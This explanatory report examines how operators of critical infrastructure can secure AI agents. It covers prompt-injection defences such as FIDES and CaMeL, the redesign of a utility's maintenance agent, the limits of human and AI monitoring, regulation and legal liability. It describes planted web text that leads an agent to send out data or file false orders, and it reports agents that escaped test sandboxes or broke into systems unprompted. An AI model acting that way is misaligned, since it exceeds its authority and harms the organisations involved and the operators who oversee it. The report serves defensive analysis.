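FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. The table gives the average share of harmless tasks completed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

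| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding security policies to an ordinary agent stops it from doing most tasks, because once the model reads one untrusted email, the system treats everything it does afterwards as untrusted. FIDES avoids much of that loss by hiding the email from the model. Travel tasks are the exception, partly because GPT-4o was bad at working with names that stand for stored content. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%.

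Many of the banking tasks failed because FIDES blocked them by design. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES blocks payments that are determined by an untrusted file. The maintenance agent has the same problem, because the utility wants it to act on the recommendations in a supplier's bulletin.

Costa and colleagues offer a partial solution, which lets the planner question a quarantined model that may answer only yes or no, or pick from a short list. A planted page can still change a "no" to a "yes", but it cannot pass its own instructions to the planner. They left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it, so those tests did not measure its value, though it could plausibly help with work like the utility's.

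Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a design rule that needs no special software. In any one session, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision.

The rule's main advantage is that a manager can apply it in a meeting. It would also have flagged the utility's decision to add web search to an agent that already read sensor data and filed work orders. But an agent that only reads web pages and files work orders satisfies the rule, because it has just two of the restricted capabilities, and it could still be used for sabotage, which does not require private data. CaMeL and FIDES take more effort to install, but they can distinguish tool calls that depend on untrusted text from those that do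 not.

### Redesigning the maintenance agent

The utility can start by removing one kind of access and seeing what it loses.

| Access removed | Attack paths that close | Attack paths that stay open | Work the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor history | Theft of readings | False work orders | Compare a transformer's temperature with last year's |
| Filing work orders (a planner files them instead) | Orders that go straight to a crew | Theft of readings; misleading advice to the planner | Handle routine orders without staff time |
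| The web (staff supply the bulletins) | Planted web pages; readings sent out in page requests; logins with strangers' keys | Harmful text in a bulletin that staff supply | Find new bulletins by itself |

Removing the agent's web access closes the most paths and probably sacrifices the least usefulness. A simple script could download new bulletins every night from the utility's existing suppliers. The agent would miss an unusual warning on a site nobody had thought to include. If another company hosts the model, that company would still receive the readings.

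If the utility wants the agent to search more widely, it can split the work between two agents, much as ASD's ACSC recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A reading agent searches the web without access to the sensor history or the work-order system, and an analysing agent reads the sensor history without web access. The reading agent passes on its findings in a fixed form, which holds a transformer type from the utility's list and one of five recommended jobs. Ordinary software checks the form and rejects anything else. The software files inspections automatically up to a daily limit, and sends any job that would take equipment out of service to a planner.

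The attacker's page can still mislead the reader, but the reader now has no sensor database to query and no readings to send. At most, the page can cause the reader to choose the wrong job from the list, so the utility may waste a few inspections before somebody notices. The attacker may also learn from the reader's visit that the utility owns that type of transformer.

The utility also loses information that doesn't fit the form, such as a bulletin's statement that a fault affects only units from one factory in humid climates. The designers can add boxes for common conditions, but a free-text box would bring back the problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. A person therefore has to handle unusual bulletins, which are often the ones where an agent's help would be most welcome.

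### Harm within the rules

All these designs depend on people writing the right policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges the burden of writing and maintaining them, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". Because the software enforces policies as written, one careless line that marks every supplier's email as trusted would undo most of the protection.

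A correct policy can also permit a bad decision. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because one transaction was large, without reading its description, which FIDES had hidden from view. The policy allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

False information can also influence which permitted steps an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to plan for everything that might appear, so its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plans usually included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice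 and get the agent to click it. A policy is little help here because the same click can close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

Sometimes a plan is harmful because its steps are in the wrong order or one is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues gave the example of an agent that responds to security alerts and may cut a computer off from the network only after confirming that it has the right one and getting approval. CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they do not naturally express such a rule. The researchers' extension to CaMeL checks the whole plan before it runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans in their test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had written the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result is little evidence of how often such plans occur. Utilities do face this problem, though, because isolating a faulty line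 is safe only if someone has first moved its load elsewhere.

These systems can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences. The delay hardly matters for a fan inspection but would rule CaMeL out for many control tasks.

Old equipment limits the choice further. A controller without passwords or encryption cannot check an agent's identity or examine a label. The utility can put a gateway in front of it to do both checks, but the controller will still accept commands from anyone who gets past the gateway or plugs into the cable behind it. Replacing the controller may have to wait for a planned outage. Until then, the utility would do better to give the agent no route to the controller.

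## Can people supervise agents that act faster than they can read?

The redesigned maintenance agent can get routine inspections filed without asking anyone, but a planner still decides on any job that takes equipment out of service. Official advice relies heavily on human checks like this one. ASD's ACSC and its partners call human oversight a prerequisite for using agents, but they also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A utility must therefore choose carefully which actions a person reviews.

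### Before, during and after an action

A person can supervise an agent in four main ways.

| Form | What the person does | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Accepts or refuses a tool call before the software runs it | The action is rare and hard to undo | Requests come so often that the person stops reading them |
| Live monitoring | Watches the agent and can interrupt it | The task takes minutes or hours | The agent does the harm in a second |
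| Review afterwards | Reads the record and reverses mistakes | The action is reversible | Data has left the network or equipment has broken |
| Emergency stop | Cuts the agent off from its tools | Someone has noticed the problem | A physical process depends on the agent |

Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when the agent has to wait for a person, and a "human on the loop" when it carries on while a person watches. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) covers both in its framework for bank examiners. The difference matters most for fast actions such as deleting a file, which nobody can interrupt. By contrast, someone watching OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face would have had days to interrupt them.

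### Who decides what needs approval

In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several agents agree before one of them takes an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve any action with high stakes. They advise operators to classify actions by their possible impact, the likelihood of harm and whether they can be reversed. Their examples of actions that deserve a human check include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

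The people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the maintenance agent could decide this itself, planted text that made it request an outage could also make it label the outage as routine. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent cleared for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

Agreement between agents may add less protection than it seems to. If two agents each miss 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad requests get past both. But two copies of the same model reading the same planted bulletin will tend to make the same mistake. The utility would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as ordinary software that compares an urgent work order with the transformer's recent temperatures.

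The example of data leaving the network is hard to apply literally, because every web search sends data out and the planner would have to approve each one. With a list of approved sites, the planner would see only attempts to reach other sites.

### What people do with approval requests

Coding agents often ask users for approval before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that people approve. A utility could estimate this by occasionally inserting a test order that its planner should refuse, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. It would have to make sure that a test order could never reach a crew.

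People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of events on their instruments but missed a few. They responded to 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it. The size of the effect may not carry over from students in a laboratory to planners who know their equipment, but the experiment gives a reason to worry that a very reliable monitor will make the person relying on it less watchful.

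Control room operators have long faced a related problem, alarm overload. After an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could not have read them all, let alone worked out which mattered. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect AI to add to this load, because its false alarms can distract operators and lead them into further errors, or cause unnecessary shutdowns. The agencies base this warning on judgement and give no figures for it.

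They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. A similar loss of skill among grid operators might go unnoticed until the AI stopped working.

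### 100 false alarms for each real one

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On a typical day, it flags the harmful action and about 100 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 101 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, 101 alarms take almost eight and a half hours, a full working day for one person. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose alarm guide many plants follow, considers an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes acceptable for a control-room operator in steady operation. The reviewer would get one roughly every five minutes, about twice that limit.

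The monitor still saves a lot of work. Reading all 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, a full working day for more than ten people. But the result depends on the reviewer as much as on the monitor. If a reviewer who has just dismissed dozens of false alarms also dismisses three in ten real ones, the monitor and reviewer together catch only about 69% of harmful actions (0.99 × 0.7).

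A lower false-alarm rate makes the job much easier:

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Reviewer's time, at five minutes an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8 hours 25 minutes |
| 0.4% | 40 | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10 | 55 minutes |

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real problems. Anthropic has tested a classifier that replaces many of Claude Code's approval requests. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Even a 9% miss rate would mean detecting only 91% of such cases, compared with 99% in the example.

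The ratio also worsens as harmful actions become rarer. If the agent took one harmful action every 100 days, the original monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. This is why CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. A utility can't work out how many people it needs from a supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" alone.

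The utility has more control over how many actions need judging. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 actions only read data, and the agent has no way to send data out. The utility could audit those occasionally and use the monitor only on the other 500. The monitor would then raise about five false alarms a day, which a planner could check properly in half an hour. Narrow permissions therefore make supervision more practical and limit the damage when it fails.

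### AI systems that watch other AI systems

The monitor in this example would often be another AI model. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing because of the sheer volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

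The argument that agents produce too much for people to review is hard to dismiss for the largest developers. Anthropic's transcript search in September left 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At one minute each, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read them. The argument is much weaker for a utility whose maintenance agent takes a few hundred actions a day, since a planner could read every consequential one.

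AI monitors have weaknesses that more computing power won't necessarily fix. Text planted on a web page can mislead both the agent and a monitor that reads the same page. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, but that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that despite AI companies' efforts to lock down their tests after this summer's incidents, the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

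Johnson reports that the October guidance from CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of NIST, cautions against relying solely on AI monitors. But the sentence he quotes in support is about testing controls before they are used. It tells developers to have both people and AI systems attack the controls, and to use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. The guidance may therefore be less firm about everyday monitoring than Johnson's description suggests.

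Both sides would use AI monitors, but they differ over how much else is needed. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's own reports against system logs.

It is sensible to also have people read a random sample of the actions the monitor passed, but this cannot show that the monitor rarely misses harmful actions. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful action every 100 days. A reviewer who read 50 random actions a day would have a 0.5% chance of seeing each miss, and would need about 55 years on average to find the first. Testing the monitor with known harmful actions measures its miss rate much sooner, but only for the kinds of harm the testers have thought of.

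### The October guidance

The October document is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It followed a summer in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said their models had escaped from test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 October, it went further and strongly encouraged every organisation that uses SI to adopt it. The agencies wrote the guidance with sandboxes rather than substations in mind, but a utility could still use much of it.

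The guidance recommends monitoring from outside the model to make sure agents don't use tools or privileges they shouldn't have. The agencies also want "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. Developers should define scenarios in advance, decide how to respond to each, and build software that enforces the response automatically. They should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and should practise this in drills.

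Deciding in advance how to respond is the most promising way to supervise agents that act faster than people can read. For example, a utility's staff can decide that any attempt to contact an unapproved server will suspend the agent's credentials. Software then applies that decision immediately, whereas a person could not react within a second. The utility still has to choose the triggers carefully, because each false alarm would interrupt the agent's work.

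Johnson reports that the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. Developers should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. A restart can usually wait for executives to meet, but an emergency stop often can't, so the utility would do better to let the operator on shift stop the agent and leave the restart to someone more senior.

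The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an "SI control incident" as a case in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, which excludes actions caused by prompt injection. This distinction is useful for studying models but would work poorly for a utility, because a planner who finds a strange work order won't know whether a prompt injection caused it. The utility needs one emergency procedure that covers both cases.

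### Stopping the agent without stopping the plant

Stopping an agent in operational technology can cause an accident if the physical process depends on that agent, whereas a developer who stops one in a sandbox usually loses only the test.

Suppose an AI system sets the speed of the pumps that fill a town's water tower, and an operator disconnects it because it is behaving oddly. If the pumps keep running at their last speed, the tower may overflow. If they stop, the town may lose pressure hours later. The operator can stop the AI safely only if something else is ready to run the pumps, such as a conventional controller that responds to the water level or a trained person.

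ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that agents should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is good advice for an agent that files work orders, where an hour's delay seldom matters. For an agent that controls pumps, engineers have to define "stop" more exactly by deciding which state is safe for each process, and that state may change with the weather or the load.

CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish between AI that only makes recommendations and AI that directly influences control. Operators can put recommendations through the process they already use to approve changes to the plant. With direct control, problems can escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies advise operators to limit such control unless a person is in the loop. Operators can use safety thresholds and readings from separate sensors to set points at which a person steps in.

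The agencies also tell operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. For the water tower, this means keeping the conventional controller installed, maintained and set for current conditions, and testing it, because a controller that nobody has tested since the AI took over may not work when it is needed.

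Manual controls, and the staff's ability to use them, also need to be maintained. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature readings and their own senses. A utility could also run the pumps without the AI for one shift a month, which would test the equipment and the staff together. These shifts cost money and give up some of the AI's benefit, so the utility should include them in the price of the system from the start.

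The maintenance agent is easier to stop, because planners can go back to ranking repairs themselves. But cutting off the agent does not recall a crew it has already sent out, so the utility also needs a way to hold the agent's recent work orders while a planner checks them. The planner should phone the crew before cancelling an order in progress, since the crew may already have moved a transformer's load onto other equipment that cannot carry it for long.

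## What do governments and regulators allow?

Much of what governments have published about AI agents is advice. Operators can legally ignore advice, but they can be fined or prosecuted for breaking a binding rule. The binding rules that already apply to a utility's agent mostly concern networks, suppliers and staff, and most of them predate commercial AI agents.

### The December 2025 advice on operational technology

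CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their principles for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Under the document's disclaimer, every action is voluntary and existing legal duties do not change, so there is no start date or penalty.

The agencies ask operators to understand AI, consider whether they need it in operational technology, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The advice on need is the most restrictive in practice. The agencies want operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before turning to a newer, more complex one. For example, if a simple temperature alarm catches a warm transformer early enough, the utility has no reason to use an AI model there.

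The agencies' best-known statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). "Almost certainly" allows for exceptions, but the agencies don't describe any.

"Safety" in this document means functional safety, so the line does not cover a model that drafts reports or answers billing questions. It is less clear whether it covers ranking repairs. The maintenance agent makes no safety decision when it puts a transformer at the bottom of the list, but the transformer could catch fire before it is repaired. A utility could follow the advice by having a planner make the final decision.

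The agencies also say that AI systems may not meet the certification standards for industrial equipment and that auditors may be unable to trace a decision. A regulator could therefore use existing safety rules to keep a language model out of a safety system, without any law that mentions AI.

### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

The May 2026 guidance on agents, from six agencies in five countries, is also voluntary. ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, including companies that develop agents. They say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad or unrestricted access. The guidance mainly covers IT and refers readers to the December principles for OT.

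The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires, or someone else acts under its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person who asked |
| Design and configuration | The set-up leaves gaps between what the agent should do and what it can do | An outdated list of permitted commands lets the agent run commands it should not |
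| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, misleads people or follows an attacker | An agent that should maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an outcome | Several agents approve a wrong payment together, and scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

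Privilege and configuration problems are familiar to any security team, and the agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. But they also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. This matters most for the behaviour and accountability categories. An employee's explanation of why she approved a payment, for example, will usually help an investigation more than an agent's explanation would.

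The original maintenance agent would fail the "low-risk and non-sensitive" test because the sensor history is sensitive, even though filing an inspection order is low-risk. The redesigned version partly passes, since its reading agent handles only public bulletins. Its analysing agent still uses sensor data, so a strict interpretation would rule that agent out even though it has no web access. The utility could reasonably decide that closing the routes for data theft matters more than how it labels the data, but it would then be departing from the advice and should record why.

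### Advice for work the agencies advise against

According to the guidance, agents already "support mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. CISA (2026) made the same point when it announced the guidance on 1 May. The agencies recommend short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for these controls.

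There is less tension if a low-risk task can lead to a high-stakes action. For example, sorting transformer warnings is routine, but a warning can require an outage. The agencies may also be writing for operators who have already gone further than the advice allows and need to limit the damage.

The guidance's conclusion suggests another explanation, that the limit is temporary. The agencies tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and elsewhere to widen access and autonomy as evaluations justify it. On this reading, an operator may eventually give agents higher-risk tasks.

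But the agencies give no threshold for moving on, and they undermine the method they recommend for deciding. They say gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". If so, an operator has no dependable way to show that its agent is ready for more, and the strict reading is the safer one for now. The document's weakness is that people could cite it to support either caution or faster deployment.

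### Binding rules

Four sets of rules can already affect an operator's agent or will do so soon.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it restricts | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of AI safety components in certain critical infrastructure | Selling or using such AI without risk management, logs, human oversight and security | 2 December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health and transport | Running networks without adequate security, and reporting serious incidents late | National laws were due by 17 October 2024 |
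| NERC CIP standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada | Access to important control systems and to information about them | July 2016 for the current framework in the US, with later dates for newer standards |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Relying on technology suppliers without contracts, testing and exit plans | 17 January 2025 |

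Only the AI Act is specifically about AI. The others apply to an agent because it is software on a network or a service from a supplier.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introduction gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example, and excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

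The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

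The maintenance agent probably falls outside this category as long as ordinary alarms still protect the transformers. An AI system that runs a town's pumps is harder to classify. It fits the definition because its failure could endanger people. But the Act's introduction describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure can function without, and a water supply needs something to run its pumps. A supplier could therefore argue that its controller is exempt, though this argument seems weak to the extent that the definition carries more legal weight than the introduction.

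These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, confirms the new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected.

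The effects of the delay may last longer than 16 months. The 2024 text largely exempted high-risk systems already in use when the rules took effect, unless their design later changed significantly. Because industrial equipment stays in use for so long, operators have a reason to install AI before the deadline, which would leave regulators with less control over the oldest systems.

Since August 2025, another part of the Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An incident counts as serious only if it has grave consequences, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident in which an agent read statistics and left a test file on a server would probably not qualify.

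### NIS2

NIS2 is an EU directive, so it takes effect through each member country's national laws, which some countries passed late. The directive requires organisations to control access to their systems, handle incidents and manage the security of their suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. For the most important organisations, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

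None of these duties is specific to agents, but a similar utility in Europe would have to account for its agent under several of them. The model provider and the host of each connector are suppliers, and the agent's credentials are a form of access. A regulator investigating a leak could ask why an agent with web search was able to read the whole sensor history.

NIS2 also sets deadlines for reporting a significant incident: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month of the notification. These deadlines would not have shortened the 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's warning, because Services Australia did not know about the breach. The duty to report falls on the organisation whose service is affected, and the time starts when that organisation learns of the incident.

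### The North American grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and US federal regulators approve and enforce them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover the bulk power system, roughly the generators and high-voltage lines that supply whole regions, but generally not the local lines that run to homes.

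The standards' strictest requirements depend on what a computer could do to the grid. The standards cover a device if its failure or misuse could harm reliable operation within 15 minutes. Grid operators then group these devices into systems and rank each system as high, medium or low impact. An agent that could open breakers on a major transmission line would qualify, but the maintenance agent probably doesn't, because it files work orders that crews carry out over days.

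The operator must place high-impact systems, and many medium-impact ones, behind a defined electronic boundary and allow through only traffic that it has a stated reason to allow. People who connect from outside must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. The operator must also record the approved configuration of each of these systems and authorise any changes to it. It would have great difficulty complying if an agent edited control settings while running.

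Separate rules require grid operators to control access to information that someone could use to attack their systems, such as network diagrams. A single transformer temperature would seldom qualify. But if a utility lets its agent read engineering files, a hosted model could fall under these rules even if the agent controls no equipment.

Some requirements assume that the user is human. Before giving someone electronic access to the more important systems, the operator must train them and check their identity and seven years of criminal history. The standards don't expressly ban agents, but an agent has no criminal history and the standards provide no equivalent check. A cautious utility would treat this gap as a reason to refuse access. Even if it allowed an agent access, the people supervising the agent would still need their own clearance.

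### Banks

DORA requires a European bank to keep a register of its technology suppliers. Where a supplier supports an important function, the bank also needs audit rights and an exit plan. A bank that used a hosted model in an agent that handled payments would therefore have to plan for the model's withdrawal. Such a plan would have helped federal agencies when they lost access to Claude in February. DORA also requires banks to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

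Since 2022, US banks have had to notify their regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. The OCC's 2026 framework for bank examiners is somewhere between advice and law. It sets out what examiners should look for, and a bank that cannot answer their questions may face formal action under older rules on sound management. Utilities have no close equivalent to a bank examiner who regularly reviews their decisions, so they can ignore advice more easily.

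### Orders to the state's own organisations

A government can restrict agents fastest within its own workforce and systems. A US president's instruction to federal agencies can take effect within hours, as the order to stop using Anthropic's models did. The 2026 US executive order on AI and cybersecurity is also an instruction to federal agencies, so it cannot by itself forbid a private utility to connect an agent. Agencies can impose duties on private companies only through contracts or powers that Congress has given them.

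China used a similar route in March 2026 to limit OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and can operate other programs there. Authorities warned government bodies and state-run companies, including large banks, against installing it on office computers. These limits are not a general ban on agents or on private use.

A limit that names a product is easy to understand and enforce, because an IT department can search its computers for that product. But it doesn't cover a new agent with a different name. A limit on what any agent may read or change would last longer but take more work to check.

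### Australia after the Medicare breach

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the timing and delivery of OpenAI's warning were inadequate. It also criticises the government. Agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but these were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Because officials were unsure how novel this one was, they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

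The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November 2026. The third asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents involving agents. The recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

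The government's own announcement that day went further. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report a cyber incident to the government quickly. The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the targets as frontier AI companies operating in Australia, so a water company that only uses an agent would probably not be among them.

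None of this is binding yet, and the government does not expect to introduce its AI safety law until 2027. The reporting duty may meet little resistance, since OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support one. The inquiry called for measures beyond this, including independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

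The review also recommends that the government explore staff exchanges with the same companies and encourage them to bring research and training to Australia. The department argues that developers know most about their models, so the government needs both their cooperation and the power to penalise them. This approach is sensible as long as the regulator's staff do not judge companies they have recently worked for or hope to join. It would help to keep the people who run the exchanges separate from those who decide on penalties.

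### Who is liable when an agent breaks in?

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is a poor fit for hacks by AI agents. Prosecutors must show that the defendant accessed a computer intentionally and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to break into another organisation. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not pursue a CFAA charge under the current law.

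Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would make them "read like a criminal indictment". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it depends on the disputed assumption that an agent's intent can be treated like an employee's. The law can attribute an employee's intent to the company, but it has no settled way to find intent in software and attribute that to the company.

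Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argues that developers can no longer claim ignorance after several such incidents. This is the strongest case for using the existing law, and each new incident strengthens it. But a developer that knows some agent may someday break into some system does not necessarily intend a particular break-in. Its state of mind looks more like recklessness, a lower standard than the CFAA sets for access.

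In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread much further than he expected and disabled part of the early internet. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access other people's computers, but not that he intended the damage. Morris did intend that access, but this intent is missing when an AI agent gains access unprompted.

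Perplexity offers a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon told the company to keep the agent off its site and sued when Perplexity carried on. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court this summer rejected a preliminary order against Perplexity and treated a person, not the agent, as the one who accesses a computer. Deciding which person is difficult. If it is the user, a planner at the utility could face more legal risk than the company that built the agent.

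Civil claims may be easier because negligence does not require intent. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. A court would ask what the company knew and which precautions it took. But a claimant usually has to show a loss, and most known incidents caused little loss. Some experts who spoke to Johnson instead want the Federal Trade Commission to treat unauthorised hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

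For the maintenance agent, US law might work out roughly as follows.

| What happens | Who might face a charge or claim | How clear is the law? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants text that makes the agent send out sensor data | The outsider | Fairly clear, because the outsider intended the theft |
| A planner tells the agent to log in with a stranger's key | The planner, and perhaps the utility | Fairly clear, if the planner knew the key was not theirs to use |
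| The agent finds and uses the key unprompted | The utility or the developer | A criminal case looks doubtful; a civil claim would depend on precautions and losses |
| The agent keeps using a supplier's site after the supplier objects | The user, the utility or the developer | Unsettled |

Britain and Australia have the same difficulty. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised, and Australia's main offence is similar. Information Age reports that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law.

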